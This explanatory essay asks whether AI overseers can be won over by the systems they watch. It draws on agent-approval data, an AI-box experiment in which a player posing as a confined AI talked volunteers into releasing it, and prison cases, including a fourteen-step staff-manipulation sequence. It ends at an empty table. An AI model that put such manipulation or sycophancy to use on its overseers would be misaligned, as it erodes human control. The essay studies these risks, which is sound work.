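# How the people who oversee an AI can be gradually won over by it

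## Who oversees an AI and what it means to be won over

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to keep its risks within bounds. Overseers watch what the system produces and step in when something looks wrong, by correcting an output, halting a process or sending the system back for retraining. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to appoint somebody, train them and give them the means to intervene. They warn that giving overseers the responsibility without the means creates an illusion of human control.

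An overseer is a person whose job is to test, monitor, approve or restrain an AI system or another person. Overseers can fail for ordinary reasons, such as having too little time or no authority to act. Less commonly, they fail because they come to side with those they oversee. Prison officers, therapists and intelligence officers have sometimes grown so close to the people in their charge over months or years that they bent the rules they were supposed to enforce. Whether long contact with an AI can have the same effect on its overseers is a newer question, and there is much less evidence about it.

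### The overseers and their contact with the model

AI companies employ staff to test each new model before release. These testers probe it for dangerous abilities, try to provoke it into misbehaving and write assessments that inform the release decision. Companies publish little about how many hours testers spend talking with a model. Many testers probably also use the company's models a good deal as tools outside the tests. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that tracked how often the company's staff stepped in while its coding agent worked. The average fell from 5.4 interventions a session to 3.3. Better models would explain the fall as easily as growing trust would.

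Far more people approve the actions of AI agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, editing files, running commands or using websites, and it may stop to ask permission before a risky step. The person who answers usually has other work to finish, and nobody has appointed them as an overseer in Gaube and colleagues' sense. Even so, they use the model a lot. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the agent Claude Code, puts average use at 20 hours a week. Each instruction leads to around ten actions, occasionally more than a hundred, and about 2,400 words of output. A typical session has about four exchanges, which gives the user close to ten thousand words to read or skip.

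In August 2026 Anthropic moved part of this job from most individual and team subscribers to a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier checks each step by default, and that manual approval returns if the classifier blocks the agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session. Users spend no less time with the agent, but they have far fewer chances to reject an action.

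Some overseers review flagged behaviour after it has happened. Automated filters pick out conversations and agent runs that look harmful, and a reviewer reads the record and decides what should happen next. These reviewers have the least contact with the AI of any overseers, since they read transcripts and don't talk with it. Sometimes another model does much of the reading. Anthropic, for example, had a model grade how severe the harm was in flagged sessions from May and June 2026.

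Outside evaluators used to have little contact too. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In the autumn of 2026, companies began to place evaluators inside their own organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week stay. A team from the nonprofit evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team interviewed roughly 15 employees and had only restricted access to unreleased models. Such evaluators may get to know the company's people better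 than the model.

### What being won over means

An overseer is won over when repeated contact leads them to put the interests of the party they supervise before their duty to supervise it. For example, a tester who has worked with one model for six months might find a worrying result and leave it out of her report because she feels the model does not deserve the restrictions that would follow.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues that helps explain what has gone wrong here. An effective overseer needs causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk), self-control (they are not exhausted or drunk) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly). The tester has the first three, and she may understand the model better than any of her colleagues.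 Only her intentions have changed, and better dashboards or more training will not restore them. Faas and colleagues are mostly concerned with overseers who lose fitting intentions because monitoring an AI for long stretches can be monotonous and stressful. The tester's case is different because a bored overseer stops caring about the job without starting to care about the model.

Being won over also goes further than identification, which is taking another's point of view and interests as partly one's own. Identification can make an overseer better at the work, since a tester who sees a situation the way the model's training frames it may predict the next failure. An overseer can also disagree with the rules without having been won over. If the same tester had reported the result in full and argued in writing that the restrictions were pointless, she would have been doing her job, whether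 or not her argument was right.

*Complacency* can make an overseer miss the same check without any change of loyalty. The overseer looks less carefully because the system has usually been right. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they can still refuse. In an experiment for the company, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which a plainly dangerous command replaced one routine request. Only 143 refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The exact figures deserve some caution because Anthropic sells the automated check that did better in the same comparison, and the testers had no project of their own to lose. Willison, a programmer who writes independently about AI tools, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points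 out that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

A decline that sets in within one session of paid test work is unlikely to come from affection for the software. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, attributes repeated approval to habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and warns against reading it as growing trust. Of the 290 reports of trouble with agents and files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who had switched approval requests off, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. The habit is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews research showing that people accept consent screens without much thought once the screens look familiar. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research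 Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurements showing that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so experience does not simply make people less attentive.

A complacent overseer can usually be told apart from one who has been won over by how they react when somebody shows them what they let through. The complacent overseer is alarmed, while the one who has been won over already knew about it and has a reason why it was all right.

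An overseer can be persuaded in a single afternoon. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in a text conversation and talked two volunteers, one after the other, into letting him out. He kept his messages private, but they worked on people who had never dealt with him in that role. A second opinion the next morning is a fair defence against a clever argument. It is less effective against an attachment built up over a year, because the overseer will still feel it the next morning and may well have passed it on to the colleague who gives the second opinion.

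*Bribery and blackmail* do not change the overseer's loyalties. An officer who smuggles a phone for money, or because a prisoner threatens to expose an earlier favour, generally knows that it is wrong and would stop if the money or the threat went away. In real cases, bribery and blackmail overlap with being won over, since an officer may do the first favour out of friendship and be threatened later. The officer's motive at a given moment still matters, because a bribed or frightened officer has a reason to accept a safe way out, while an officer who has changed sides does not want one.

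*Capture of a regulator by a company* is the hardest to distinguish in practice from being won over by an AI. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to obtain regulation and then have it run for their own benefit. A captured official favours a firm because of its people, its money and the jobs it may offer later. AI evaluators face the same pressure. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from within, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each firm expects to put at least $1 billion into building up such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A company can also shape what an evaluator publishes without winning anybody over. METR's *Independent Assessment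 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative. If an evaluator softens a finding after four months inside a company, they may be protecting a model they have grown fond of, the people at the next desk, or the next contract, and the published text would read the same in each case.

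### The psychology of gradual attachment

Social psychologists have studied several processes that could lead a properly detached overseer to develop divided loyalties. The evidence for these processes is uneven, and some of the most famous findings have held up poorly.

People tend to like what is familiar. Moreland and Beach (1992), in *Exposure Effects in the Classroom*, had four women of similar appearance attend a lecture course between zero and fifteen times without talking to anyone. At the end of term, the students rated the women who had come more often more favourably. This "mere exposure" effect is among the better-supported findings in the field. However, Montoya and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-Examination of the Mere Exposure Effect*, pooled decades of experiments and found that liking rises at first but falls with further exposure, so long contact alone does not guarantee fondness.

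Favours create a sense of debt, which is why a shopper who takes a free piece of cheese feels awkward about walking away. Falk (2007), in *Gift Exchange in the Field*, enclosed gifts with some of about 10,000 letters asking for charitable donations. People who received a small gift gave 17% more often than those who received none, and people who received a larger gift gave 75% more often. This is good evidence from real behaviour, but the debt may not last. Gneezy and List (2006), in *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, gave temporary workers an unexpected pay rise and found that they worked harder for only a few hours. These experiments tested single gifts, so they do not settle whether useful help from a model every day would renew an overseer's sense of debt or come to be taken for granted.

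A small concession can make a larger one easier. A parent who allows ten more minutes before bed on Monday may find half an hour harder to refuse on Thursday. In a classic experiment, Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance Without Pressure*, asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. About 17% agreed with no earlier request, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. Few later experiments found nearly as large an effect. Beaman and colleagues (1983), in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, found a small average effect, and many of the studies they pooled showed none. Gradual commitment therefore has a weak effect in the laboratory, where there are usually only two requests. But a prisoner or a patient may make hundreds, and can choose each one based on how the last one went.

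The last process is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with one's own conduct. People can ease it by changing the belief, so someone who has queued two hours for a restaurant is inclined to praise the meal. An officer who has broken a rule for a prisoner could likewise decide that the rule was silly or the prisoner unusually trustworthy. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) paid students to tell the next participant that a tedious task was fun. Those paid one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid twenty, supposedly because one dollar was too little to justify the lie. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested the theory in 39 laboratories with almost 4,900 participants. Students who wrote an essay against their own opinion shifted towards what they had written, but they shifted just as much when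 they had little choice about writing it, although the theory predicts that free choice should matter. People do seem to bring their beliefs into line with what they have done, but the standard explanation for this is in doubt.

These experiments all lasted between a few minutes and one university term, mostly involved strangers and trivial stakes, and never followed a person with a duty to refuse.

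Popular writing sometimes cites "Lima syndrome", in which hostage-takers come to sympathise with their hostages, as an example of being won over. The name comes from a single siege. In December 1996 members of the Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement seized the Japanese ambassador's residence in Lima with hundreds of guests inside, and within weeks they had let most of them go. They may have done so out of sympathy, or because fourteen captors could not feed and guard hundreds of people and releases looked good during negotiations. Nobody could ask them afterwards, because soldiers killed all fourteen when they stormed the building in April 1997. Lima syndrome is not a recognised diagnosis and has almost no research behind it, so claims about AI overseers should not rest on it.

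### Why human cases come into it

There are very few documented cases of an overseer siding with an AI. Prisons, clinics and intelligence services have decades of cases in which staff sided with the people they oversaw, and many ended in an official inquiry with powers to question witnesses and read the files. Such inquiries can trace a relationship from the first small favour to the last serious breach, over a longer period than any laboratory study could cover. But an inquiry opens when something has gone badly wrong, so the record tends to leave out the officer who chatted with the same prisoners for twenty years and never bent a rule. The cases are therefore good evidence of how an overseer can change sides, but not of how often it happens.

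Researchers have to test whether any of this carries over to AI. A prisoner remembers favours, knows what he wants and may have years to get it, while a model may start each session with no memory of the last one, and the company may replace it within months. Other differences could make a model more likely than a prisoner to win people over. It is available at any hour and helps with nearly everything its user asks. It may also show sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which can arise when developers train models on human approval.

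An AI can be sycophantic without planning to be, and the rest of the process doesn't require a plan either. Being won over is defined by what happens to the overseer's priorities, whatever the AI's aims are, if it has any. People have grown attached to ships and old cars and made poor decisions as a result. If overseers turn out to become attached to AI models, that won't show whether the models intend anything.

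## The 2015 escape from Clinton prison in New York

Clinton Correctional Facility is a maximum-security prison in Dannemora, New York, about 25 miles south of the Canadian border. Late on 5 June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, crawled through a steam pipe and climbed out of a manhole beyond the prison wall. A Border Patrol agent shot and killed Matt three weeks later, and a state police sergeant shot and captured Sweat two days after that. Staff had helped both men. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised prisoners in a tailor shop, had smuggled in hacksaw blades and agreed to drive the getaway car. Gene Palmer, a correction officer for 27 years, had supplied paint, lent tools and finally delivered a packet of frozen meat with more tools inside.

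Catherine Leahy Scott, then New York's Inspector General, published a 150-page report on the escape in June 2016. Her staff heard from more than 170 witnesses, according to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape*, and the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later* still ranks the report as the most comprehensive account of the case. Matt was dead, and the three most important witnesses all had reasons to slant their accounts. Mitchell and Palmer had faced prosecution, and Sweat liked to take credit for the plan.

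### Joyce Mitchell

Mitchell had worked at Clinton since 2008, and colleagues knew her as easy on prisoners. Erik Jensen, a former prisoner who worked in the tailor shop in about 2012, told Shapiro for *NY Prison Escape* (2015) that she and Sweat already behaved like old friends, and that she brought him coloured pencils and once a big plate of barbecue. According to Leahy Scott, quoted in *2 years ago, a pair of killers made a prison break* (Shapiro, 2017), Mitchell's personal relationships with Matt and Sweat began in mid-2014.

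In her statements to the police, set out in order in WTKR's *Ex-prison worker Joyce Mitchell's confession* (2015), Mitchell first describes how Matt talked to her every day, treated her with respect and made her feel special. He then asked her to ring his daughter and check that a painting he had sent had arrived. Mitchell told the daughter that she was not supposed to be calling and was doing it as a favour to Matt. She knowingly broke a rule, but for a reason many people would find decent. After that, she texted the daughter whenever Matt wanted her to. Leahy Scott thought that the early favours, about nine months before the escape, had shown Matt how willing Mitchell was to break rules for him.

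In November 2014, after looking up Matt's pictures online, Mitchell asked him to paint her children as an anniversary present for her husband, Lyle, who also worked at the prison. In exchange she agreed to buy Matt a pair of boxing gloves, and he gave her a prison-approved catalogue to order them from. He also asked for two pairs of glasses with lights on them, saying that he and Sweat planned to paint at night. The anniversary passed without a portrait, but she kept bringing him brownies and other food.

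The prison moved Sweat out of the tailor shop as rumours spread about him and Mitchell. Business Insider's *'Caught up in a fantasy'* recounts that Mitchell kept in touch with him through notes that Matt carried. She declared her love in her notes, and Sweat later told investigators that he wrote back only to placate her. Sweat and Matt began to plan their escape in January 2015. By Sweat's account in KREM's *5 ways inmates escaped 'Little Siberia' prison*, Matt was sure that Mitchell would bring in whatever they asked for.

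Mitchell soon gave Matt six hacksaw blades. He told her at first that the tools were for making frames. She said she learned otherwise when he kept coming to work tired and, after a few days, admitted that he and Sweat had cut through their cell walls and were going down into the pipes. In her statements, Mitchell said she supplied the blades in May, according to Yang's *Read Joyce Mitchell's POV On The NY Prison Escape*. The first batch must have come earlier, because Matt's cell already had a large hole in it on 21 March. It is unclear when she found out what the blades were for, but she told nobody and kept supplying the men.

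That spring the relationship with Matt became sexual. Mitchell told police that he grabbed and kissed her in April and later forced her into sexual acts, and that she kept quiet because she feared for her husband. Leahy Scott wrote of numerous sexual encounters in the shop and treated Mitchell as a willing accomplice. By then Mitchell was acting for the men. She smuggled in a road atlas and telephoned about rental cabins in Vermont (Virtanen, 2016, *Upstate prison escapees had plans to go to Mexico*). She also accepted painkillers from Matt to drug her husband on the night of the escape, after which the plan was to kill him. Sweat said Mitchell wanted this, while she said it was Matt's idea and she had only pretended to agree. *How two convicted killers escaped from a New York prison* (Global News, 2016) does not resolve the conflict.

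Mitchell said she had wanted attention and "the thought of a different life". Towards the end she told the men that she would not go through with it, and they threatened to have her husband hurt, according to an account in MPR News' *Official* (2015). On the night of the escape she went to hospital with a panic attack, and the men came out of the manhole to find no car. She still had not warned anyone. A judge later sentenced her to a minimum of two years and four months and a maximum of seven years in prison. She seems to have gone along with the plan mostly out of affection, though fear later helped to keep her silent.

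### Gene Palmer

Palmer had dealt with the two men for longer. In a signed statement quoted by GantNews, he said he met Matt in 2009 and Sweat about a year later. By about 2013 he was buying them paint from a craft shop. Matt gave him at least ten paintings and three drawings, mostly of Palmer's family, and told him what other prisoners were doing illegally. Sweat told investigators that he and Matt let staff have the pictures very cheaply because they expected to need help one day.

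In the eight months before the escape, Palmer lent Sweat pliers and a screwdriver four times and let him onto the catwalk, a service passage behind the cells, to alter the electrical boxes. Palmer said he watched the work and took the tools back before his shift ended. He believed Sweat and Matt wanted to cook in their cells, though he admitted that taking them onto the catwalk without authorisation was "totally inappropriate". He also got the two men neighbouring cells and warned Matt of possible searches. When he escorted prisoners back from the tailor shop, he did not frisk them or send them through the metal detector. Leahy Scott concluded that Palmer was almost certainly the officer walking beside Matt when Matt carried the hacksaw blades to his cell.

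In late May 2015 Palmer took Matt a pound of frozen minced beef that Mitchell had left for him, with blades and drill bits hidden in it. Palmer knew that the meat itself broke the rules. According to The Columbian, the district attorney saw no reason to think Palmer knew about the escape plan, but relied partly on a polygraph test, which is weak evidence. Leahy Scott held him responsible for delivering contraband whether or not he knew what was in the meat. After the escape Palmer burned some of the paintings and hid others in the woods. He pleaded guilty and received a six-month jail sentence.

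Palmer's lawyer defended the arrangement as ordinary prison work, in which officers try to earn some trust from prisoners because prisoners pass on information that has helped to stop fights and stabbings. This is partly right. An officer whom nobody talks to will miss a good deal, and friendly conversation can be a boundary crossing, meaning a departure from the usual professional role, that does no harm. But warning a prisoner that his cell may be searched does not help the prison to learn anything. Nor did it help when Palmer had Matt hide tubes of paint above an air vent while Sweat was under investigation. By then Palmer was putting the prisoners' interests before his duty, even if he still thought of himself as a sensible officer doing small favours.

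Mitchell went from a phone call to an escape plan in about nine months, and most of her steps were bigger than the one before. Palmer, by contrast, traded favours with the prisoners for years, and the favours didn't grow much. They became dangerous because the prisoners found a new use for the access he gave them, so an overseer's favours can do great harm without escalating.

### The safeguards that existed on paper

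Clinton had rules that should have stopped the plot at several points. Gate officers were supposed to search employees' bags, but they did not search Mitchell's when she brought in the blades. The Christian Science Monitor's *Frozen meat* (2015), an early report, alleged that she had won over the officers with baked goods, but Leahy Scott's explanation was that officers had long neglected to search staff bags at all.

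Night counts failed in much the same way. Officers were supposed to see each prisoner's skin, according to the Belfer Center's *The Dannemora Prison Break*, a study of the case for people who guard nuclear sites. But they let men sleep entirely covered, so a dummy under a blanket was enough to fool them. Sweat worked in the tunnels on about 85 nights, during which officers should have made more than 400 checks. Leahy Scott found that any one of those checks, done properly, would have exposed him. Some officers skipped their rounds and falsified the records, according to New York NOW's *Report finds multiple failings led to 2015 prison break*. Sweat said he went out every night except for a few when he did not know the guards on duty. Those guards may have been no stricter than the rest, but he could not predict what they would do.

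Each day a computer drew up a random list of cells to search, and staff then chose one cell from it. This restored the discretion that the random list was meant to remove. Nobody searched Sweat's cell in the year before the escape. Officers searched Matt's cell, which was about 48 square feet, on 21 March 2015 but missed an 18½-by-14½-inch hole in the back wall.

The prison also supervised its civilian staff poorly. Mitchell's managers knew she gave prisoners food, and officers had seen her behave improperly with them. A supervisor testified that she had put Mitchell in charge of the shop despite Mitchell's reputation because "staff shortages and production pressures left her no option", WTSP reports.

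Somebody raised the alarm about Mitchell and Sweat, and by February 2015, four months before the escape, officials were looking into an alleged relationship. They did not interview relevant witnesses, according to Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape*. Two sources told ABC News that officials questioned Mitchell and closed the matter for lack of evidence. The prison kept her apart from Sweat but did not watch her more closely, and it left her working with his closest friend. Leahy Scott doubted whether the corrections department could investigate itself, since many of its internal investigators were former guards who were reluctant to criticise old colleagues. Some Clinton staff refused to cooperate with her inquiry even with immunity from prosecution, according to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape*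 (2016).

Most of these failures came from complacency. No one had escaped from Clinton in living memory. The officers who skipped the counts had no known attachment to Matt or Sweat, but the escape depended on their lapses as much as on Mitchell's help. Complacency could also harm prisoners. Jack Beck, who monitored New York prisons for the Correctional Association, blamed the same failures of oversight for widespread violence by staff.

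### A second relationship at the same prison

After the escape, the department replaced Clinton's superintendent, installed new cameras and metal detectors, and made cell inspections more thorough. Three months after the escape, the prison hired Denise Prell, who went to work in the tailor shop. Between May and September 2017, Prell had a romantic relationship with a prisoner there. The two kissed and exchanged love letters. Prell smuggled in beef jerky, sweets and cash, and used a false name and a prepaid phone to hide the contact. Leahy Scott described the relationship in a second report, published in August 2018 and summarised in BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018).

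Prell knew what had happened to Mitchell. Before the arrest, the department had picked her to advise Patricia Arquette, who played Mitchell in a television series about the escape. Inside Edition's *Married Prison Worker Details Affair With Inmate* quotes Prell as later saying that "you make yourself justify why it is OK". That fits cognitive dissonance, though a remark made after conviction cannot show what she thought at the time. She pleaded guilty to 25 misdemeanour counts, according to East Idaho News, and got a year in jail. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Prison tailor shop supervisor the other one gets jail time* (2018) reports that the prosecutor had asked for the maximum because the offences were serious and prolonged.

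The department cited the arrest as proof of a "cultural shift" at Clinton, in a statement carried by Bob 94.9's *Former Prison Employee Has Inappropriate Conduct with Inmate* (2017). The claim has some merit, since an officer noticed that Prell was acting strangely in the shop, and this time investigators followed it up before anyone escaped. Still, the relationship had lasted about five months, and the tighter checks had not kept out food or money. Leahy Scott's surprise inspections for her report found officers sleeping on duty at Clinton and another prison, using mattresses, alarm clocks and a hammock. She praised the reforms already made and asked for more training for civilians on manipulation by prisoners, and for better sightlines in the tailor shops. The reforms probably made it more likely that somebody would notice a staff member who had been won over, but they did not prevent it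 from happening again in the same workshop.

### What forensic psychiatrists made of the case

The psychiatrists Cooke, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Professional Boundaries in Corrections*, compare Mitchell's case with what can go wrong in therapy. They see a series of small acts leading to larger ones, which American prison trainers call a set-up, and they think feelings like those between patient and therapist made it possible. They distinguish boundary crossings, which are usually minor, isolated and considered in advance, from boundary violations, which are harmful and repeated. Mitchell's first call to Matt's daughter might have passed for a crossing if she had told her supervisor about it, but she kept it to herself, so nobody could stop the next favour.

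Their comparison also shows how prison work differs from therapy. Officers and prisoners have to share space for long periods, and officers have little chance to talk a relationship over with an outsider. Cooke and colleagues cite research suggesting that officers who feel undervalued come to feel closer to prisoners. Palmer's remark to a radio interviewer in 2000 that a guard's life was as miserable as a prisoner's fits that research, although many guards who never broke a rule might have said the same.

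The article cites a 2009 review by the US Department of Justice, which found that the federal prison employees with the most prisoner contact drew the most allegations of sexual abuse. Allegations per employee were highest in food services, recreation and education or vocational training. An allegation isn't proof of abuse, and more contact creates more occasions for both true and false complaints. But the pattern suggests that prisons should pay attention to staff like Mitchell, who worked beside the same men every day, as well as to uniformed officers.

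Colleagues can also protect an officer who becomes involved with a prisoner. In another of the article's cases, a federal officer, Nancy Gonzalez, had a relationship with a prisoner, Ronell Wilson. When other prisoners tried to report it, officers who had themselves been involved with Gonzalez shielded her, and those prisoners suffered reprisals.

For prevention, Cooke and colleagues recommend better training and experienced supervisors to whom staff can bring their worries. Clinton's training had covered this subject only briefly. Officers received 320 hours of instruction, but the course on attitudes in supervision included only a 25-minute video on how prisoners manipulate staff. Civilians received 40 hours, which also touched on manipulation. More training is a reasonable recommendation, but the article does not test whether it works, and Prell's knowledge of Mitchell's case did not protect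 her.

Cooke and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from news stories alone, and chose their three cases because official documents were available. That makes the facts more reliable, but it leaves out cases that never reached an inquiry or a court. Similarly, Leahy Scott's report shows how Mitchell got from a phone call to a getaway plan, but not how many employees make such a call and go no further, or how often a colleague ends the matter by speaking to them privately. Jensen remembered officers bringing in venison and sharing bowls of food with prisoners they liked. If that was as common as he said, sharing a meal was a poor predictor of an escape.

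## What prisons teach staff about manipulation by prisoners

Prison staff in the United States and Britain learn to expect manipulation in stages, in which a prisoner picks out an officer, befriends them and works up to a demand the officer feels unable to refuse. An older account, from the 1950s, explains how officers can give in to prisoners even when nobody has set out to manipulate them.

### How guards lose authority without a plot

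The sociologist Gresham Sykes (1956) studied a maximum-security prison in New Jersey with about 1,100 prisoners. In *La corrupción de la autoridad y la rehabilitación* (the Spanish translation of his article), he found that guards often failed to report offences, passed on forbidden information and neglected basic security. Some joined prisoners in openly criticising senior officers. Bribery was seldom the reason, because subtler pressures were usually enough.

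The first pressure on guards was to be friendly with prisoners. A guard spent his whole shift among the people he controlled, with no office to retreat to and no subordinate to deliver unpopular orders, and prisoners ridiculed him if he was cold. He also had grievances against his superiors, and prisoners readily sympathised because they resented the same people. Some guards enjoyed knowing a famous swindler. Others decided that a man jailed for deserting his wife, or one who kept insisting he was innocent, was not really a criminal.

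Guards also depended on prisoners' cooperation. Superiors judged a guard by how quiet and clean his cell block was, but he could not force hundreds of prisoners to obey on his own. If he kept calling for help or handing out punishments, he became a nuisance to managers who were short of staff. One of the best rewards he could offer was to overlook offences, as Sykes (1998) also argues in *Society of Captives*. He also had reason to keep prisoners' goodwill because he might one day be taken hostage in a riot, a fear that guards rarely mentioned but their wives did.

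Finally, guards handed over small duties. A prisoner who delivered the post might start locking and unlocking doors, then help check the cells during a count. The guard let this happen because he was lazy or trusting, and he might later find that prisoners were running much of the block. When a newly assigned guard tried to take the duties back, prisoners defended the arrangement as custom. A guard who had allowed it himself risked an anonymous note to his superiors about his past lapses.

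Sykes did not know how common any of this was, and he had studied only one prison, in New Jersey. The criminologist Lombardo later disputed his account with data from Auburn prison in New York. Glaser and Fry (1987) argue that those data were unsuitable for this and cite a survey at a federal prison in Fort Worth that supported Sykes. Their own research in three Californian prisons found that guards lost authority when they traded favours with prisoners and when they let prisoners take over their duties. So at least these two processes seem to occur well beyond New Jersey.

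They also come with the job. A stronger guard who replaces a weak one still depends on the prisoners' cooperation. The prisoners don't need a plan either, which makes this account easier to apply to AI than one that requires a schemer. An overseer who needs a model's help to finish her own work, and lets it fill in her checklists, has given up some control whatever the model is like. But this is only an analogy, because the evidence here is about guards.

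### The set-up in fourteen steps

*Games Criminals Play* (Allen and Bosta, 1981) describes step by step how prisoners set up staff to be manipulated. It draws on case histories, is written for prison and police staff, and includes a self-test for traits that make a person easy to manipulate. Prisoners may work as a team, it says. "Observers" gather information, "runners" ask for small items to see who will give in, and "turners" befriend the employee and use the friendship to persuade the employee to break rules. "Pointmen" keep watch during the illegal favours.

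By 1999 a version of the model had 14 steps, and its author estimated that the average set-up took about 19 months. Suppose the target is a new officer in a prison laundry. Prisoners (1) observe how she handles emergencies, gives orders and talks about home. They (2) select her because she seems friendly, trusting or inexperienced, then (3) test her limits, perhaps by asking for a pen to see whether she hands it over.

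In the next eight steps they wear down her professional distance:

- One of the prisoners (4) builds a feeling of togetherness, for example by praising her work, and (5) offers sympathy when she has had a bad week.
- He (6) pleads for help, typically over a family crisis. Richard Matt's request that Joyce Mitchell ring his daughter was a mild version of this.
- He (7) encourages her to see the two of them as "we" and the prison's management as "they", and (8) offers to protect her.
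- He (9) hints at sex and (10) begins touching her casually, such as by putting a hand on her shoulder.
- The prisoners (11) spread rumours about her, so that other staff avoid her and she relies on the prisoners more.

The prisoners then demand (12) a "shopping list" of contraband and perhaps sexual favours. They force her with (13) a "lever", such as a threat to report what she has already done. In (14) the "sting", she must either comply or take the consequences. The 1999 version calls these last three steps together the point of no return.

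During the first eleven steps nobody breaks the law, and the prisoners commit only minor infractions. Colleagues can watch a set-up for months without recognising it, which is a good reason to teach staff about it. The early steps are also poor warning signs, because they can be innocent. A prisoner who offers condolences when an officer's mother dies has completed step five, but he may be sincere.

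"Point of no return" may also be bad advice. An officer who has smuggled in one phone and believes she cannot go back has less reason to confess before she smuggles in a second. The prisoner has leverage over her because she fears what her employer will do, much as the guards in New Jersey feared an anonymous note. A prison can weaken that leverage by treating early admissions leniently. *Professional boundary violations in prisons* (Kelly and Potter, 2023), a review of 20 studies, lists amnesty programmes among the recommended remedies, though it also lists tighter surveillance.

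In British prisons, *conditioning* means gradually changing how a member of staff behaves towards a prisoner. In *Prison Officers* (2024), a written answer to Parliament, the justice minister Edward Argar said that corruption by a minority of staff was "often" the result of conditioning and manipulation by prisoners, but he gave no figure.

### What prisoners have told researchers

The most direct evidence on set-ups comes from prisoners who formed relationships with staff. For *Prison guard predators*, Worley, Marquart and Mullings (2003) interviewed 32 prisoners face to face, all of whom the prison system had investigated between 1995 and 1998 for inappropriate relationships with security officers. Worley and colleagues identified three types of "turner", each with its own motives and behaviour, and concluded that prisoners are very persistent in trying to start such relationships.

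Evans, Smyth and Worthington (2025), in *What aspects of staff, prisoner and systemic attributes…*, reviewed 12 American studies of sexual relationships and abuse between staff and prisoners. They found that some prisoners who pursued staff wanted goods to sell, some enjoyed embarrassing staff, and others wanted a romance. A prisoner in love may take most of the early steps of a set-up without planning to ask for contraband.

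The 32 interviews show that some prisoners do set out to compromise staff, but they are much weaker evidence of how prisoners in general behave. Worley and colleagues interviewed only men and women whom the authorities had already investigated, and one would expect people chosen because they had apparently succeeded to be persistent. Prisoners may also enjoy claiming that they outwitted an officer, as David Sweat did after the Clinton escape. A later article, *Preventing Fatal Attractions* (Worley, Tewksbury and Frantzen, 2010), also uses 32 interviews, apparently the same ones, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

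In *Crossing the Line*, Dial and Worley (2008) surveyed 367 male prisoners in the southern United States about their relationships with female staff. They compared "boundary violators", meaning prisoners who had broken a known boundary in any way, with prisoners who reported no relationship. Friendship with a female officer was the most common violation (85%) and a reverse-charge phone call to one was the rarest (3%). Seventy per cent of prisoners said female officers discussed personal problems with them.

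Men who had served more than six years were significantly more likely to be violators. They may have become better at choosing whom to approach, or had more time to make a friend. Prisoners at the lowest security level were also more likely to be violators, perhaps because they could move around more freely. Violators more often behaved in manipulative or intimidating ways. They were also more likely to think that female officers feared prisoners, flirted with them and wanted attention.

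These findings all depend on the prisoners' word. A man who has pursued an officer has an obvious reason to say that she flirted first, and nobody asked the officers. Dial and Worley also built their study on Allen and Bosta's model, so it is not an independent test of that model. A prisoner could count as a violator just by making friends with an officer, so the category is very broad. The gap between 85% and 3% suggests that friendliness is common and some more serious steps are rare. To find out whether friendliness leads to those steps, researchers would have to follow the same officers and prisoners over time.

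Much of the field has similar problems. Peterson and Kim (2025) note in *Staff as a conduit for contraband* that earlier researchers relied on non-probability samples, meaning they did not choose participants at random from the population they wanted to describe. Several of the American studies also reuse the same Texas data.

In a 2001 study included in Evans and colleagues' review, Marquart and colleagues focused on the staff instead, examining the personnel files of 508 punished employees and interviewing 12 supervisors. The most important change they identified was that staff came to think of the prisoner as an ordinary person who happened to be in prison, and disregarded what he had done. Those who fell in love had often been through a separation or another upheaval at home. The files leave out anyone who was never caught, but they suggest that an employee's circumstances matter as well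 as a prisoner's skill.

### How many officers are investigated in England and Wales

The Ministry of Justice's *Prison Officers* (2026), a written answer by the minister Jake Richards on 25 March, gives figures for prison officers investigated over an alleged inappropriate relationship with a prisoner or former prisoner. The last column gives penalties for the same type of misconduct.

| Year to 31 March | Officers investigated | Officers given a penalty |
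|---|---:|---:|
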